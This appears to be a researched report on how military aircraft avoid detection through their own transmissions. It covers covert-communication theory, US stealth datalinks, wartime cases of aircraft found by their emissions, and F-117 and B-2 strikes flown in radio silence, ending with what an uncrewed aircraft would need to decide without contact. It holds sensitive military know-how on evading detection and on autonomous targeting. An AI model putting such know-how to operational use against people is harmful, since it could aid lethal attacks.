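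A short burst gives the listener less time to add up energy. If the aircraft transmits for only 10 milliseconds, the detection distance in the example shrinks again, from 27 km to about 9 km. But at 1 Mbit/s, the aircraft can send only 1,250 bytes in that time. That is enough for a status report, but the target picture takes 0.8 seconds. Sending the picture in 10 milliseconds would need 80 times the power, and a listener ready for the burst could detect it from about three times as far away as the 0.8-second transmission.

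A short burst is more likely to go unnoticed if the receiver has to search for its frequency. If a receiver takes ten seconds to scan its band, a 10-millisecond burst has about one chance in a thousand of occurring while the receiver is on the right frequency. The 0.8-second picture transmission has about one chance in twelve.

### Absorbing air and laser light

Oxygen in the air strongly absorbs radio waves at around 60 GHz. At an altitude of 10 km, Ghashghai puts the loss at 4 to 5 dB per kilometre. A signal between two aircraft 5 km apart would lose 20 to 25 dB, which they could make up with better antennas or more power. By the time it reached a listener 50 km away, it would have lost at least 200 dB and be undetectable. The same absorption rules out a 200 km link, so at fighter altitudes these frequencies suit only aircraft flying close together. Ghashghai recommends them for aircraft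 above 18 km, where the air is thin enough for longer links but the atmosphere still shields the signals from listeners on the ground. These frequencies offer less protection from an enemy aircraft flying nearby.

A laser beam can be far narrower than any radio beam from a fighter, with almost no side lobes. A beam that spreads by a hundredth of a degree would be only 35 m wide at 200 km. Ghashghai considered lasers the most robust option above the clouds, at about 12 km and higher, and cited an Air Force estimate of less than 150 pounds (68 kg) for a drone's terminal. Laser hardware has probably improved in the more than twenty years since then, but clouds still block the light. An aircraft that descends below them to identify a target loses the link just when its operator needs the picture. Vibration also makes it hard to keep such a narrow beam pointed at the other aircraft.

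### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a limit on how much information a sender can hide in noise. It assumes a listener who knows exactly how strong the noise is and how the sender's radio works, and who lacks only a secret code the sender and the friendly receiver agreed on beforehand.

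Time and bandwidth determine how many separate signal values, or channel uses (n), the sender can transmit. A 1 MHz channel allows about two million a second. The proof shows that the number of bits the sender can transmit reliably and undetected grows only in proportion to √n. If the sender attempts more, then as n increases, either the listener becomes certain to detect the transmission or the friendly receiver can't decode it.

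"Undetected" has an exact meaning here:

α + β ≥ 1 − ε

where α is the probability that the listener raises a false alarm, β is the probability that the listener misses a real transmission, and ε is a small number that the sender chooses. For a listener who merely tosses a coin, α + β is exactly 1, so ε measures how much better than guessing the listener can do.

The square root comes from the statistics of noise. Over n channel uses, noise with an average power of σ² adds up to about nσ², but the total varies at random by roughly σ²√n. The sender's energy has to disappear within that variation, so it can grow only with √n. At such low power, the number of bits is proportional to the energy, so it also grows with √n. The average signal power reaching the listener must therefore be lower the longer the transmission lasts. The proof keeps it to

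P = 2√2 ε σ² / √n

With ε = 0.1 and a 1 MHz channel, a one-second signal must be about 5,000 times weaker than the noise when it reaches the listener. If the signal is no stronger at the friendly receiver than at the listener, Shannon's formula for channel capacity gives about 290 bits, enough for a set of coordinates. A signal lasting a hundred seconds can carry only ten times as many bits.

Good antennas let an aircraft send more data unnoticed, but the amount still grows only with the square root of the transmission time. If the signal is a thousand times stronger at the friendly receiver than at the listener, roughly as in the earlier example with the listener 50 km away, the 100-kilobyte picture takes about 8 seconds to send. Ten pictures take about 13 minutes rather than 80 seconds, because the sender has to reduce its power to hide the longer transmission. Continuous video can't stay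 hidden from such a listener, because sending at any constant rate eventually reveals the sender. The same law applies to spread spectrum, so a hundred times the bandwidth allows only ten times as many hidden bits.

The first test of the law with radio equipment came more than a decade later, in *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio* (Bali, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). The experiment connected a sender, a receiver, a listener and a noise generator by cable, and ran a thousand trials at each of eight durations, from half a second to nearly six seconds. When the sender followed the law, the listener's error rate stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing, at every duration. When the sender transmitted at a constant rate instead, the best detector made fewer errors the longer the transmission lasted.

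The experiment also revealed practical difficulties. The sender transmitted in a few secretly chosen time slots, so both ends needed very precise clocks and a list of the slots in advance. The two radios could not exchange the usual signals to establish contact, because that would have given the sender away. The sender's radio also leaked a faint signal at its carrier frequency even while it was transmitting only zeros, so radio silence may require switching the transmitter off.

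### When the listener is unsure of the noise

Real listeners don't know the noise level exactly. It changes with temperature and other radio traffic, and their instruments have calibration errors. A slight rise in energy might come from an aircraft or from higher background noise, and listening for longer doesn't reveal which. The sender can then keep transmitting at a constant rate without being detected.

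*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) found that earlier work had overstated this advantage by assuming that the noise was at the worst possible level for the listener. If the listener knows the noise to within 1 dB either way, the earlier rule would let the signal reach the listener at 46% of the nominal noise power. The paper's formula, which averages over the possible noise levels, allows only 3.7% when ε is 0.1.

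That is still nearly 200 times what the square-root law permits for a one-second transmission. In a 1 MHz channel it would carry about 53 kbit/s, even with no advantage from the antennas, so sending the target picture would take 15 seconds. But a defender can reduce the uncertainty by calibrating its receivers more carefully, and a commander would be relying on an error in the enemy's equipment without knowing how large it was.

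A sender can also transmit more without being noticed if the listener doesn't know when the message will come, because the listener then has to monitor the whole day for a message of a few seconds (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, *Hiding Information in Noise*, 2015).

A jammer can create uncertainty on purpose. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) proves that if a jammer varies its power at random, a sender can transmit covertly at a constant rate without coordinating with the jammer. The paper adds that an enemy's own jamming might help in the same way. *Covert Communication in Continuous-Time Systems* (2020) weakens part of this result by describing a detector that cancels some of the interference, but it also finds ways for the sender to maintain a constant rate. In *UAV-Assisted Downlink Satellite Covert Communication*, Nguyen and Ha (2025) replace the jammer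 with a drone whose ordinary transmissions help conceal a satellite's signal to a user on the ground.

Other recent papers study drones that themselves try to transmit unnoticed. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting UAV Attitude for Covert Communications*, point out that a rotary-wing drone tilts to accelerate, and its fixed antenna tilts with it. A manoeuvre that brings the drone closer to its friendly receiver can therefore swing the beam towards a listener. In their simulations, route plans that ignored tilt overestimated how much the drone could safely send. *Integrating Sensing into Covert Communications* (2026) considers a drone that has a 32-element antenna but only out-of-date information about a moving listener's direction when it transmits. In *Energy-Efficient UAV Covert Communications via Metaheuristic Optimization* (2026), several listeners pool their findings on whether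 a drone is transmitting, and each also jams while it listens.

These models assume the drone has at least approximate locations for the listeners. A combat aircraft often won't have this information, because receivers that transmit nothing are hard to find.

### The links in service

In an article from Air Force Materiel Command, Mike Therrien, who ran airborne networking at a US Air Force development centre, said of using voice radio in defended airspace, "As soon as I talk, I give myself away." The Air Force's main datalinks offer different degrees of protection.

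| Link | Signal | Users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | All directions, near 1 GHz | Most US and NATO combat aircraft | Reveals the sender |
| Intra-Flight Data Link (IFDL) | Low probability of intercept | F-22 only | Incompatible with the F-35's link |
| Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) | Narrow beams, 12–18 GHz | F-35 | Incompatible with the F-22's link |
| Common Data Link | Directional, near 10 or 15 GHz | Mainly reconnaissance aircraft | Side lobes |
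| Protected Tactical Waveform | Frequency hopping, by satellite | Terminals with a suitable modem | Distance to the satellite |

Ghashghai puts Link 16's capacity at about 200 kbit/s, enough to send the target picture in four seconds, but Link 16 transmits in all directions. The Common Data Link carries 10 to 274 Mbit/s, easily enough for video. Ghashghai found that a good receiver could detect the Common Data Link's side lobes even after designers had weakened them, and recommended combining low side lobes with spreading and short transmissions.

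Edwards Air Force Base's *Multiple F-35s take to the skies to test communication data links* describes MADL as a directional link with a high data rate, which F-35s use to share information on threats. Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator* says that its narrow beams reduce the risk of interception and that its small antennas fit easily on the aircraft. Neither account gives the beam's width or the strength of its side lobes, so outsiders can't work out how far away a listener could detect it.

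A satellite link's beam points up, away from receivers on the ground. But a geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km away, where the signal is some 32,000 times weaker than at 200 km. A large antenna on the satellite can make up much of the difference, but any extra power the aircraft transmits also strengthens its side lobes. A 3-degree beam is nearly 1,900 km wide when it reaches the satellite, so an enemy satellite nearby could also receive it.

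MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes the Protected Tactical Waveform as resistant to jamming and hard to intercept. It rapidly switches frequency in a sequence available only to authorised terminals. The laboratory's demonstration included a secure voice call and transmissions under changing interference. These tests concern resistance to jamming and don't show how far away a listener could detect the terminal.

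### Two aircraft that cannot talk

The F-22 and F-35 both have links designed to preserve their stealth, but the two links are incompatible. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the aircraft had to share data over Link 16 instead, which compromises their stealth. Even Link 16 worked in only one direction, and two articles in Air & Space Forces Magazine differ on which. *The F-22 and the F-35 Are Struggling to Talk to Each Other* reports that the F-22 could receive Link 16 but not transmit on it. The other article reports that it could transmit but not yet receive.

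Money has been more of an obstacle than physics. The Air Force had planned to put MADL on the F-22 and the B-2 as well, but the F-22's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that budget pressure was likely to delay the F-22 installation. Industry has since worked on translators. Osborn (2021), in *Lockheed Martin*, reports that Northrop Grumman was testing a radio that converts data between the two links, and repeats the company's claim that the radio preserves stealth by using fewer modules. The article doesn't give the signal's power or direction, which matter much more to stealth than the number of modules. An uncrewed aircraft joining such a force needs either the same link as its controller or a translator within range.

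### Pointing and relaying

With a narrow-beam link, both aircraft have to know where to point. At a distance of 200 km, an aircraft that turns across its partner's line of sight at 250 metres a second leaves a 3-degree beam in about 20 seconds and the 35-metre laser beam in less than a tenth of a second. The two can agree on routes and contact times before take-off, but an uncrewed aircraft may leave its route to look at a pop-up target. To restore contact, one of them may then have to transmit over a wider angle, which is easier to detect.

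A relay aircraft shortens the distance each signal must travel and can translate between data links. The National Interest's *F-22s and F-35s Have a Problem* reports that the Air Force was exploring the stealthy XQ-58A drone for this role. But a relay that passes the data on by Link 16 transmits in all directions, so the enemy can locate it even if the strike aircraft's beam goes unnoticed.

The relay also reflects radar. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the usual threshold for calling a drone stealthy at a radar cross-section of 0.1 square metres. If a relay has a hundred times the strike aircraft's cross-section, a radar can detect it from about three times as far away as the strike aircraft. The relay therefore has to stay further from the radar, so its link to the strike aircraft needs more power.

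## Past wars in which aircraft were found by their transmissions

Defenders have often learned that bombers were coming by listening for their radio signals, and in the Second World War they also used those signals to guide fighters to the bombers. Aiming a missile this way is much harder. The men who shot down the F-117 stealth aircraft over Serbia in 1999 describe finding it by radar, though writers sometimes cite it as an example of aiming by radio signals.

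### British bombers over Germany

The Luftwaffe could learn about a British night raid before it began by listening to RAF crews test their radios in the hours before take-off. German listeners worked out from these tests roughly how many bombers would fly and from which airfields, according to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*. German fighters used this information to catch bombers as they left. They destroyed almost 100 aircraft over Britain in the year from October 1940, though O'Dell doesn't say how many of those they found through radio interception.

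From March 1942, many bombers navigated by Gee, which used pulses from ground transmitters and required the aircraft only to receive them. By August the Germans were jamming it over occupied Europe. H2S, which the RAF introduced in January 1943, didn't depend on distant stations because each bomber carried its own radar, which mapped the ground below from the echoes. But H2S transmitted a signal wherever the bomber went, as did Monica, a small tail radar that bleeped when another aircraft approached from behind.

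German night fighters could home on H2S radar with a receiver called Naxos and on Monica radar with one called Flensburg, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). A German ground receiver, Korfu, gave bearings on aircraft using H2S.

On the night of 22 October 1943, the RAF sent 569 bombers to Kassel and lost 43 of them, or 7.6%. According to the official history of the Royal Canadian Air Force, German controllers used Naxos to detect the bombers' H2S radar transmissions and measure their volume. They also had fighters shadowing the bombers, and radars modified to cope with the metal foil the British dropped to hide the raid. Even so, they recognised Kassel as the target only when bombs began to fall there. Listening helped them follow the raid, but it is impossible to say how many of the 43 losses it caused.

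Flying without the radar was also dangerous. The Canadian squadrons of No. 6 Group had less H2S equipment than some other groups, and they lost 12 of their 107 aircraft that night, or 11.2%, compared with 6.7% for the rest of the force. The Canadian history suggests that these crews had more trouble staying on course in bad weather and strayed out of the protective foil.

British losses were worst in early 1944, when Bomber Command had to withdraw a third of its bombers from operations. O'Dell attributes much of the German success to passive tracking of the bombers' navigation and electronic warfare sets. Aircrew Remembered, a website about wartime airmen, repeats the aviation writer Bill Gunston's stronger view that Monica caused more bomber losses than any other single device.

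The dates make Gunston's claim doubtful. The Germans had captured Monica sets by March 1943, but most sources date Flensburg's entry into service to spring 1944, according to Ghost Bombers' *January 1944*. The RAF stopped using Monica around the middle of that year, so German crews could use Flensburg against it for only a few months, mostly after the worst of the losses. Homing on H2S was also a new skill. Experienced crews from one German unit were still practising it in January 1944, against sets mounted in a German aircraft and a captured American bomber.

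In July 1944, a German crew mistakenly landed a night fighter carrying Flensburg in England. The RAF tested the device against its own bombers and then removed Monica from them. Fishpond, which had already replaced some Monica sets, gave a similar warning using part of the H2S signal, so it added no transmission. Bomber Command kept H2S because navigators needed it, but restricted its use early in the flight.

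These changes didn't stop the Germans from hearing raids assemble. On 4 November 1944, their listening service detected a force bound for Bochum while it was still gathering over the English coast. Fighters took off early enough to get among the bombers, and 28 of the 749 crews failed to return. The Government of Canada's history attributes the losses partly to the route, which took the bombers a long way over Germany. Cloud over France had forced the planners to choose it.

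The RAF also tried homing on transmissions, with less success at first. Its Serrate device could detect a German night fighter's radar from up to 100 miles away and show its direction, but the crew still had to find the aircraft in the dark. In the last months of 1943, the five squadrons that hunted German fighters with Serrate or their own radars had few combats and only one confirmed victory.

### North Vietnam and PURPLE DRAGON

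In early 1966, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, compared the timing of American air raids with Morse messages sent to or from Chinese forces in North Vietnam. They linked messages to between 80 and 90% of the missions in ROLLING THUNDER, the fighter-bomber campaign against the North. The messages stopped when the United States paused the bombing from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966. When told of this, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff slammed his fist on the desk and shouted, "Goddam it, we've been penetrated!", according to the NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a partly declassified history.

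In December 1966, the US Pacific Command sent teams, under the name PURPLE DRAGON, to find the leaks. They followed each kind of operation from planning to completion and looked for details an enemy could use.

The clearest figures are for B-52 strikes on South Vietnam. North Vietnamese stations sent out alerts before 34% of these strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. (The history dates this figure to all of 1966 in one place and to December 1966 in another.) The flight from Guam took five or six hours, so a typical alert must have gone out before the bombers took off and could not have been caused by anything they transmitted in the air.

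One likely source of the warnings was air traffic control. The B-52s needed filed flight plans and altitude reservations before passing from one control zone to the next, and the control centres then broadcast the bombers' routes and times. After the military acted on PURPLE DRAGON's recommendations, the share of strikes preceded by an alert fell to 5% in April 1967, and the average warning fell to less than half an hour.

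The drop is not fully reassuring, because it counts only alerts from two stations that the NSA had identified. The enemy also listened to "heavy artillery" warnings, which were given in plain speech to keep friendly aircraft clear of an area. These revealed the target and time of almost every B-52 strike, usually 10 to 30 minutes before the bombs fell. A silent uncrewed aircraft could have the same problem if its own side has to announce where it will be so that others can avoid it.

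PURPLE DRAGON could do little to help the ROLLING THUNDER crews, because North Vietnamese radar could detect them anyway. The teams considered changing how the refuelling aircraft used their radios, but decided this would complicate refuelling without significantly shortening the enemy's warning. The United States lost 228 fixed-wing aircraft in missions against the North between January and September 1966, according to an extract from the NSA history posted on the codebreaking website Station HYPO. Because radar also gave warning, that total doesn't show how many aircraft were lost through careless communications.

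The study also covered uncrewed aircraft. Transport aircraft from Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam, released reconnaissance drones to photograph North Vietnamese and Chinese territory, and the NSA found evidence that the enemy knew about flights in advance. Much of this part of the history is still secret, but one of the remedies was a secure teletype link between the bases at Bien Hoa and Da Nang, which was working within a week. The link protected messages about the drones sent between people on the ground, but did not change the drones' own signals.

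A prisoner said that twice in 1967 his battalion overheard American reconnaissance aircraft, learned that fighters were about to attack its position, and left before they arrived. This leak is closer to the problem of a drone reporting a target to its operator. Encryption would have hidden the words, but soldiers who detected a transmitter overhead might still have decided to move.

### The F-117 over Serbia

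On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign, a Yugoslav battery shot down an F-117 near Belgrade with an S-125, a missile type that entered service in 1961. The pilot had attacked his target and was returning to Italy, according to The Aviationist's *Here’s how the Serbians were able to detect and shoot down an F-117 Stealth jet* (2016).

The S-125 missile has no seeker. A radar on the ground tracks the aircraft and the missile, and the battery steers the missile by radio. The crew therefore needed radar, or at least a clear view through a camera, to hit the aircraft, whatever first alerted them to it. The rival explanations are mostly about how the crew knew where to look.

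Low-frequency radar is the simplest explanation for how the battery found the F-117. Its P-18 search radar worked at a wavelength of about two metres, where stealth shaping is less effective. The P-18 could direct the more precise SNR-125 radar, which guided the missiles. Dragan Matić, the sergeant who fired the missiles, said that the battery detected the F-117 at 50 to 60 km. That range is plausible for the P-18, but he was recalling it years later.

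The battery's commander, Zoltan Dani, said in 2007 that his men saw the aircraft on radar when its bomb doors opened. *When a Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk was downed*, an enthusiast's account, repeats this explanation. Open doors make the radar echo much larger, but only for a few seconds. If the distance Matić gives is right, an F-117 flying straight towards the battery at 250 metres a second would have taken nearly three minutes to get from there to 13 km, where the battery fired. The doors might explain one glimpse, but not both the first detection and the final track. The explanation is even weaker if the pilot had already turned for home.

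Predictable routes would have made the search much easier. The National Interest's *When Serbians Shot Down a U.S. Air Force F-117 in the Kosovo War* reports that the battery anticipated the flight path and switched on its high-frequency radar several times for 20 seconds each. Matić put the limit at 17 seconds. The crew were also practising emissions control, because NATO aircraft could attack a radar that stayed on. Such short transmissions are of little use unless the operators already know roughly where the target will be. According to the enthusiast's account, no Prowlers, American radar-jamming aircraft, were threatening the battery that night, so Dani could keep his radars on longer than usual.

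The battery could have learned which route to watch from intercepted communications. Dani said in a 2005 interview that he had listened to NATO pilots talking to their radar aircraft and learned about their routes and bombing plans. If so, other crews may have revealed the F-117's route without its pilot transmitting anything. But this is Dani's own claim, and it is about the campaign in general, not a particular message about this aircraft. Other veterans of the battery have also challenged his control of the story, partly over who deserves the credit.

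Some reference works state as fact that Tamara, the Czech system that locates aircraft by the arrival times of their signals, detected the F-117. The first-hand accounts from Matić and Dani don't support this. Tamara can detect only aircraft that transmit, and F-117 pilots normally kept their radios silent near the target. A stray signal might have told the battery where to point its radar, but Tamara could not have guided an S-125 missile. Unless someone produces a record of such a signal, the better explanation is that the battery found the aircraft by radar, helped by its predictable route.

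### Missing comparisons

These cases are known because somebody lost aircraft or noticed enemy messages. A silent mission that reached its target and came home leaves no comparable evidence. Its report would be the same whether the enemy missed the aircraft because the crew kept quiet or because the radar operators were watching elsewhere.

To measure the benefit of silence, a historian would need similar aircraft flying the same route on the same night, some transmitting and some not. The raid on Kassel comes closest, and there No. 6 Group, which had less radar equipment, suffered heavier losses. But it was also the newest and least experienced group in Bomber Command, so even that comparison is poor.

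None of these aircraft used a modern narrow-beam link. The H2S radar swept its beam in a full circle around the bomber, and the Vietnam-era warnings went out by ordinary voice radio to anyone with a receiver. A narrow beam would have reached far fewer of those listeners, but their receivers were also primitive by current standards.

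## Crewed stealth strikes flown in radio silence

Crewed stealth aircraft have bombed heavily defended targets without radio contact, and those missions are the nearest precedent for a silent strike by an uncrewed one. The best documented are those of the F-117, a single-seat American attack aircraft that carried two laser-guided bombs. It had no radar, because even a radar that is switched off reflects enemy signals, and its radio antennas retracted beneath the skin, according to HistoryNet. With the antennas retracted, a pilot could probably hear little or nothing, whereas an aircraft under ordinary radio silence can still receive.

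### A mission in January 1991

At 2:51 a.m. on 17 January 1991, Major Greg Feest dropped the first bomb of the air war against Iraq. His target was an air defence centre in a bunker at Nukhayb, about 240 km inside the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Strike by Stealth* (1992) follows his flight. Dale Zelko, who flew to Baghdad the same night and was shot down by a Yugoslav battery eight years later, has described the routine F-117 pilots followed.

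The aircraft's inertial navigation system worked out its position from a known starting point by measuring every turn and change of speed, without sending or receiving signals. Ground crew needed 43 minutes to align it using the exact coordinates of the aircraft's shelter, and could not move the aircraft during that time. Feest entered the latitude and longitude of each checkpoint and of the target before take-off. The F-117 did not yet have satellite navigation, and a pilot whose inertial system failed in flight could not restart it, so he had to find the nearest airstrip and land.

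The jets took off 20 seconds apart and avoided each other by timing and height. About 25 minutes later they met their tankers by keeping to a schedule, without a radio call. Once the tanker's boom was in place, the pilot and the boom operator could talk over an intercom line running through it. Each pilot topped up near the border and waited for his "push time", his approved time for entering Iraq.

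Air Combat Command's *Pilot Operational Procedures* (1995) describes another way for F-117s to meet a tanker under emissions control. The tanker flies past the runway, and the first fighter pilot runs up the engines when the tanker is 5 nautical miles away and releases the brakes at 2. The two aircraft measure that distance with radio navigation sets, which transmit, so this method limits radio emissions but does not eliminate them.

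Zelko says the pilots would "stealth up" before the border, and after it "we're not talking and we're not squawking". Squawking means sending identification replies. American fighters were flying to their patrol positions above the F-117s that night, so without those replies the plan had to keep the fighters from mistaking an F-117 for an Iraqi aircraft.

Inside Iraq, the autopilot flew Feest's aircraft from checkpoint to checkpoint. Receivers showed him which radars were searching, and he steered to avoid them. On the run to the target, the computer placed cross hairs over the bunker's calculated position on an infrared picture of the ground. Feest compared the picture with an aerial photograph strapped to his leg, recognised the outline of the bunker and some of its support buildings, and moved the cross hairs to the centre of the roof. When the display showed that he was in range, he checked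 his position, judged the computer's aim correct and pressed the release button. A laser on the aircraft marked the spot until the bomb hit. About twenty minutes later he bombed a second target, through anti-aircraft fire so heavy that he doubted he would survive.

An average mission lasted about five and a half hours, including 60 to 70 minutes over Iraq. On the way out, two F-117s would meet at an agreed place, at an exact second and at different heights, and then, with only minutes of fuel left, look for a tanker.

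Commanders had little news of the aircraft until then. Wing leaders had privately prepared for losses as high as 50% on the first night, according to Kaufman in *Nighthawk pilots reflect on F-117's legacy*. Feest listened to the pilots check in near the tanker, ticked off their call signs, and found that everyone had survived. Back at the base, other pilots watched CNN, whose signal passed through a Baghdad tower on the target list. They counted down to the moment when the broadcast should stop, and it did.

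### Bombs dropped and bombs withheld

*Nighthawks Over Iraq* (Myers, 1992) is the F-117 wing's official chronology. The declassified copy on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive of Gulf War documents, credits the pilots with 1,600 direct hits in 1,300 combat sorties, without loss or damage. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk* gives 1,271 sorties and a mission success rate of 80%.

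*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that many claims about the F-117 and other advanced weapons were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. It put the F-117's bomb hit rate at 41 to 60%. According to The Independent's summary, the probability that an F-117 released its bomb was only 75%, and at best 80% of the released bombs hit, which gives the upper figure of 60% (0.75 × 0.80). The Spokesman-Review reported that the GAO also could not corroborate a third of the hits the Pentagon claimed.

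The Air Force's supporters objected strongly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that an earlier summary of the study gave the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had performed no better than older, cheaper systems. That argument was mostly about value for money. The fact that pilots did not release a quarter of the bombs is more relevant to a silent uncrewed aircraft.

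Bad weather accounts for many of the bombs that pilots did not drop. On 23 January 1991, 13 F-117s set out to attack bridges with 26 bombs. The pilots dropped three and kept the other 23, according to a daily log on GulfLINK. Two days later, one wave of eight jets recorded eight hits, four misses, three system malfunctions and three bombs withheld in bad weather, according to another log page on GulfLINK.

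A laser can't mark a target through cloud, so a pilot who couldn't see the target had little reason to drop a bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001) reports that in Kosovo in 1999, commanders forbade F-117 pilots to release a bomb unless they were sure they could guide it to impact. Jack Hayes, an F-117 pilot who did intelligence work for those missions, said many pilots reached their targets but could not attack. The success rate was lower than in 1991, but by his account F-117s caused none of the campaign's roughly 20 cases of unintended damage.

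### The B-2 and targets that change on the way

The B-2, a stealth bomber with a crew of two, first saw combat over Kosovo. It carried satellite-guided bombs, so it could attack through cloud, and it hit more than a dozen targets on each mission. The bombers flew from Missouri and back, a trip of about 30 hours, so a plan was roughly half a day old by the time the crew reached Yugoslavia. At first, crews attacked the targets they had at takeoff. Later in the campaign, planners sent some crews new coordinates by satellite radio, which the crews entered into the bombs' guidance systems in flight. Over Afghanistan in 2001, where the longest B-2 mission lasted about 44 hours, crews again received changes on the way.

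A B-2 spends most of such a flight over oceans and friendly countries, where it can acknowledge a message at little risk. It has to go silent only near enemy defences, and its orders may then be one hour old instead of fifteen hours old. An uncrewed bomber could fly the same way, and people could approve any changes to its targets before it goes silent.

Late changes can also introduce mistakes. During the American invasion of Panama in December 1989, commanders cancelled part of an F-117 mission at the last minute. In the confusion over the remaining target, an army barracks, the second pilot aimed at the wrong point and hit it exactly, according to HistoryNet.

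Satellite guidance also changed what the crew had to check. On 7 May 1999, a B-2 dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the agency had meant to target a Yugoslav arms procurement office but had located it wrongly. The crew hit the building at the coordinates they had. The two trained people on board could not have caught the mistake, because neither had any information that would have exposed it.

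The B-2's best-known silent mission was on 22 June 2025, when seven of the bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) each on Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the bombers had flown for 18 hours with "minimal communications" and met their escorts in a tightly timed manoeuvre. That phrase does not show what messages the crews could receive or how late anyone could have called them back.

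These targets suited a silent attack because they could not move and American analysts had studied Fordow for years. According to Caine, planners assigned six bombs to each of two ventilation shafts at Fordow, the last as a reserve in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. A computer could follow a contingency plan like that, but the Air Force still had two people in each cockpit. B-2 pilots take turns sleeping on long flights, but both are awake for weapons release, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A new flight path for the 'invisible' bomber*.

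### Dora Farms

The Iraq war opened on 20 March 2003 with an attack on Dora Farms, an estate near Baghdad where a CIA source said Saddam Hussein was spending the night. According to the blog *Today in Manhunting History* (2012), American officials understood that he would be in a *manzul*, which could mean a place of refuge or a bunker. Cruise missiles could not destroy a bunker, so the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked whether F-117s could carry bunker-piercing bombs there before dawn.

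Preparing an F-117 mission could take six hours, but dawn was about four hours away. The general in charge needed President Bush's decision by 3:15 a.m. and received it at 3:12. Two jets took off at 3:38.

The pilots, David Toomey and Mark Hoehn, had been reviewing different targets that evening. "All I know is to put bombs on coordinates at a certain time," Hoehn told the tanker's boom operator, according to Kenney's *Bombs over Baghdad*. He learned only at the debriefing that Saddam might have been at the target.

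Commanders could have recalled Hoehn only through the tanker, while he was connected to it. The control tower had used a signal lamp to clear his and Toomey's jets to taxi and take off, and both flew with their antennas retracted and their transmitters off. Hoehn's secure radio had also failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Baghdad Strikes* (2003). Toomey refuelled first and went ahead. The tanker then took Hoehn north into Iraq to save time, and he confirmed over its intercom that the mission was still on. After he left the tanker, probably nobody could have reached him. If he was then 300 km from Baghdad and flying at 250 metres a second, he was out of contact for the last 20 minutes of the flight there.

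Ships and submarines fired 45 cruise missiles at the estate about an hour after the jets took off. Nobody could recall the missiles, so from then on a message to the pilots could have stopped only part of the attack.

The satellite guidance on one of Toomey's bombs failed, and according to the blog, he got out the instruction manual and restarted it. Low cloud covered Baghdad. In 1991 the pilots would probably have had to take their bombs home, but the new guidance kits, which had reached the base only a day earlier, could use satellite signals instead of the laser. Hoehn could not see the target, so he checked his cursor's position against the Tigris and other landmarks, judged that it was within a few metres, and released his bombs at 5:30. According to the blog, the pilots saw the target for six seconds through a gap in the clouds, but Hoehn's own account contradicts this.

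On the way home, Hoehn extended his antennas again and called a radar aircraft for directions to a tanker. The first sign of the attack at headquarters was a Sky News report of explosions.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the strike successful the next day, CBS News later reported, but Saddam was alive. An American colonel who searched the site told the Associated Press in May that his team had found no bodies and no bunker. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* attributes fifteen civilian casualties to the attack and blames faulty intelligence.

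Clear weather would not have saved the mission, because no F-117 sensor could show who was asleep in a house. The radio silence mattered in a narrower way, because nobody could have told the pilots if the CIA's source had corrected himself at 5:15.

In an attack on 7 April, by contrast, the crew was in radio contact throughout. Intelligence placed Saddam in the Mansur district of Baghdad, and a radar aircraft passed the target to a B-1, a bomber that is not stealthy. The crew bombed the target 12 minutes after getting the order and 47 minutes after the tip. Officials said they had spent most of the 47 minutes discussing whether to attack. The bombs killed 18 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003), and Saddam survived again. Radio contact was of little help because headquarters had the wrong information. None of the 50 American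 air strikes on Iraqi leaders in that war killed its intended target.

### What the crew still decided

After contact ended, these crews still had several decisions to make. An uncrewed aircraft has to handle each of them in some other way.

| Decision | What the pilot did | What an uncrewed aircraft needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft in the right place? | Compared landmarks with the navigation system | Cameras that match the ground to stored images, and a limit on error |
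| Is this the right target? | Compared an infrared picture with a photograph | Image matching, with a threshold for certainty |
| Has something changed nearby? | Looked at the display and used judgment | Software that recognises people and vehicles, or a rule to hold fire if the scene differs |
| Can the bomb hit accurately? | Kept the bomb in cloud or smoke | A rule against release without a clear view or reliable guidance |
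| What if a threat appears? | Steered around it or carried on | Stored responses and limits on leaving the route |
| What if equipment fails? | Restarted it or went home | Automatic restarts and conditions for giving up |

The F-117's autopilot already did most of the flying, and a rule against dropping the bomb when cloud hides the target is simple to program. Responses to surprises in the air may not be much harder to program. HistoryNet reports that when an Iraqi fighter with a light on seemed to be following an F-117, the F-117's pilot shook it off with a gentle turn.

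Recognising a fixed target is more difficult, but the pilots' method suggests that software with a good map and a recent photograph could do it. In *A Strike by Stealth*, Major Robert Eskridge describes finding a bunker in Baghdad by looking four streets north of a boulevard and three blocks east of the river, then in the yard of the third building from the corner.

F-117 pilots flew to assigned targets that they had studied beforehand. They could not find a mobile missile launcher that way, because a launcher moves. Their missions are therefore a poor precedent for attacking a pop-up target in radio silence.

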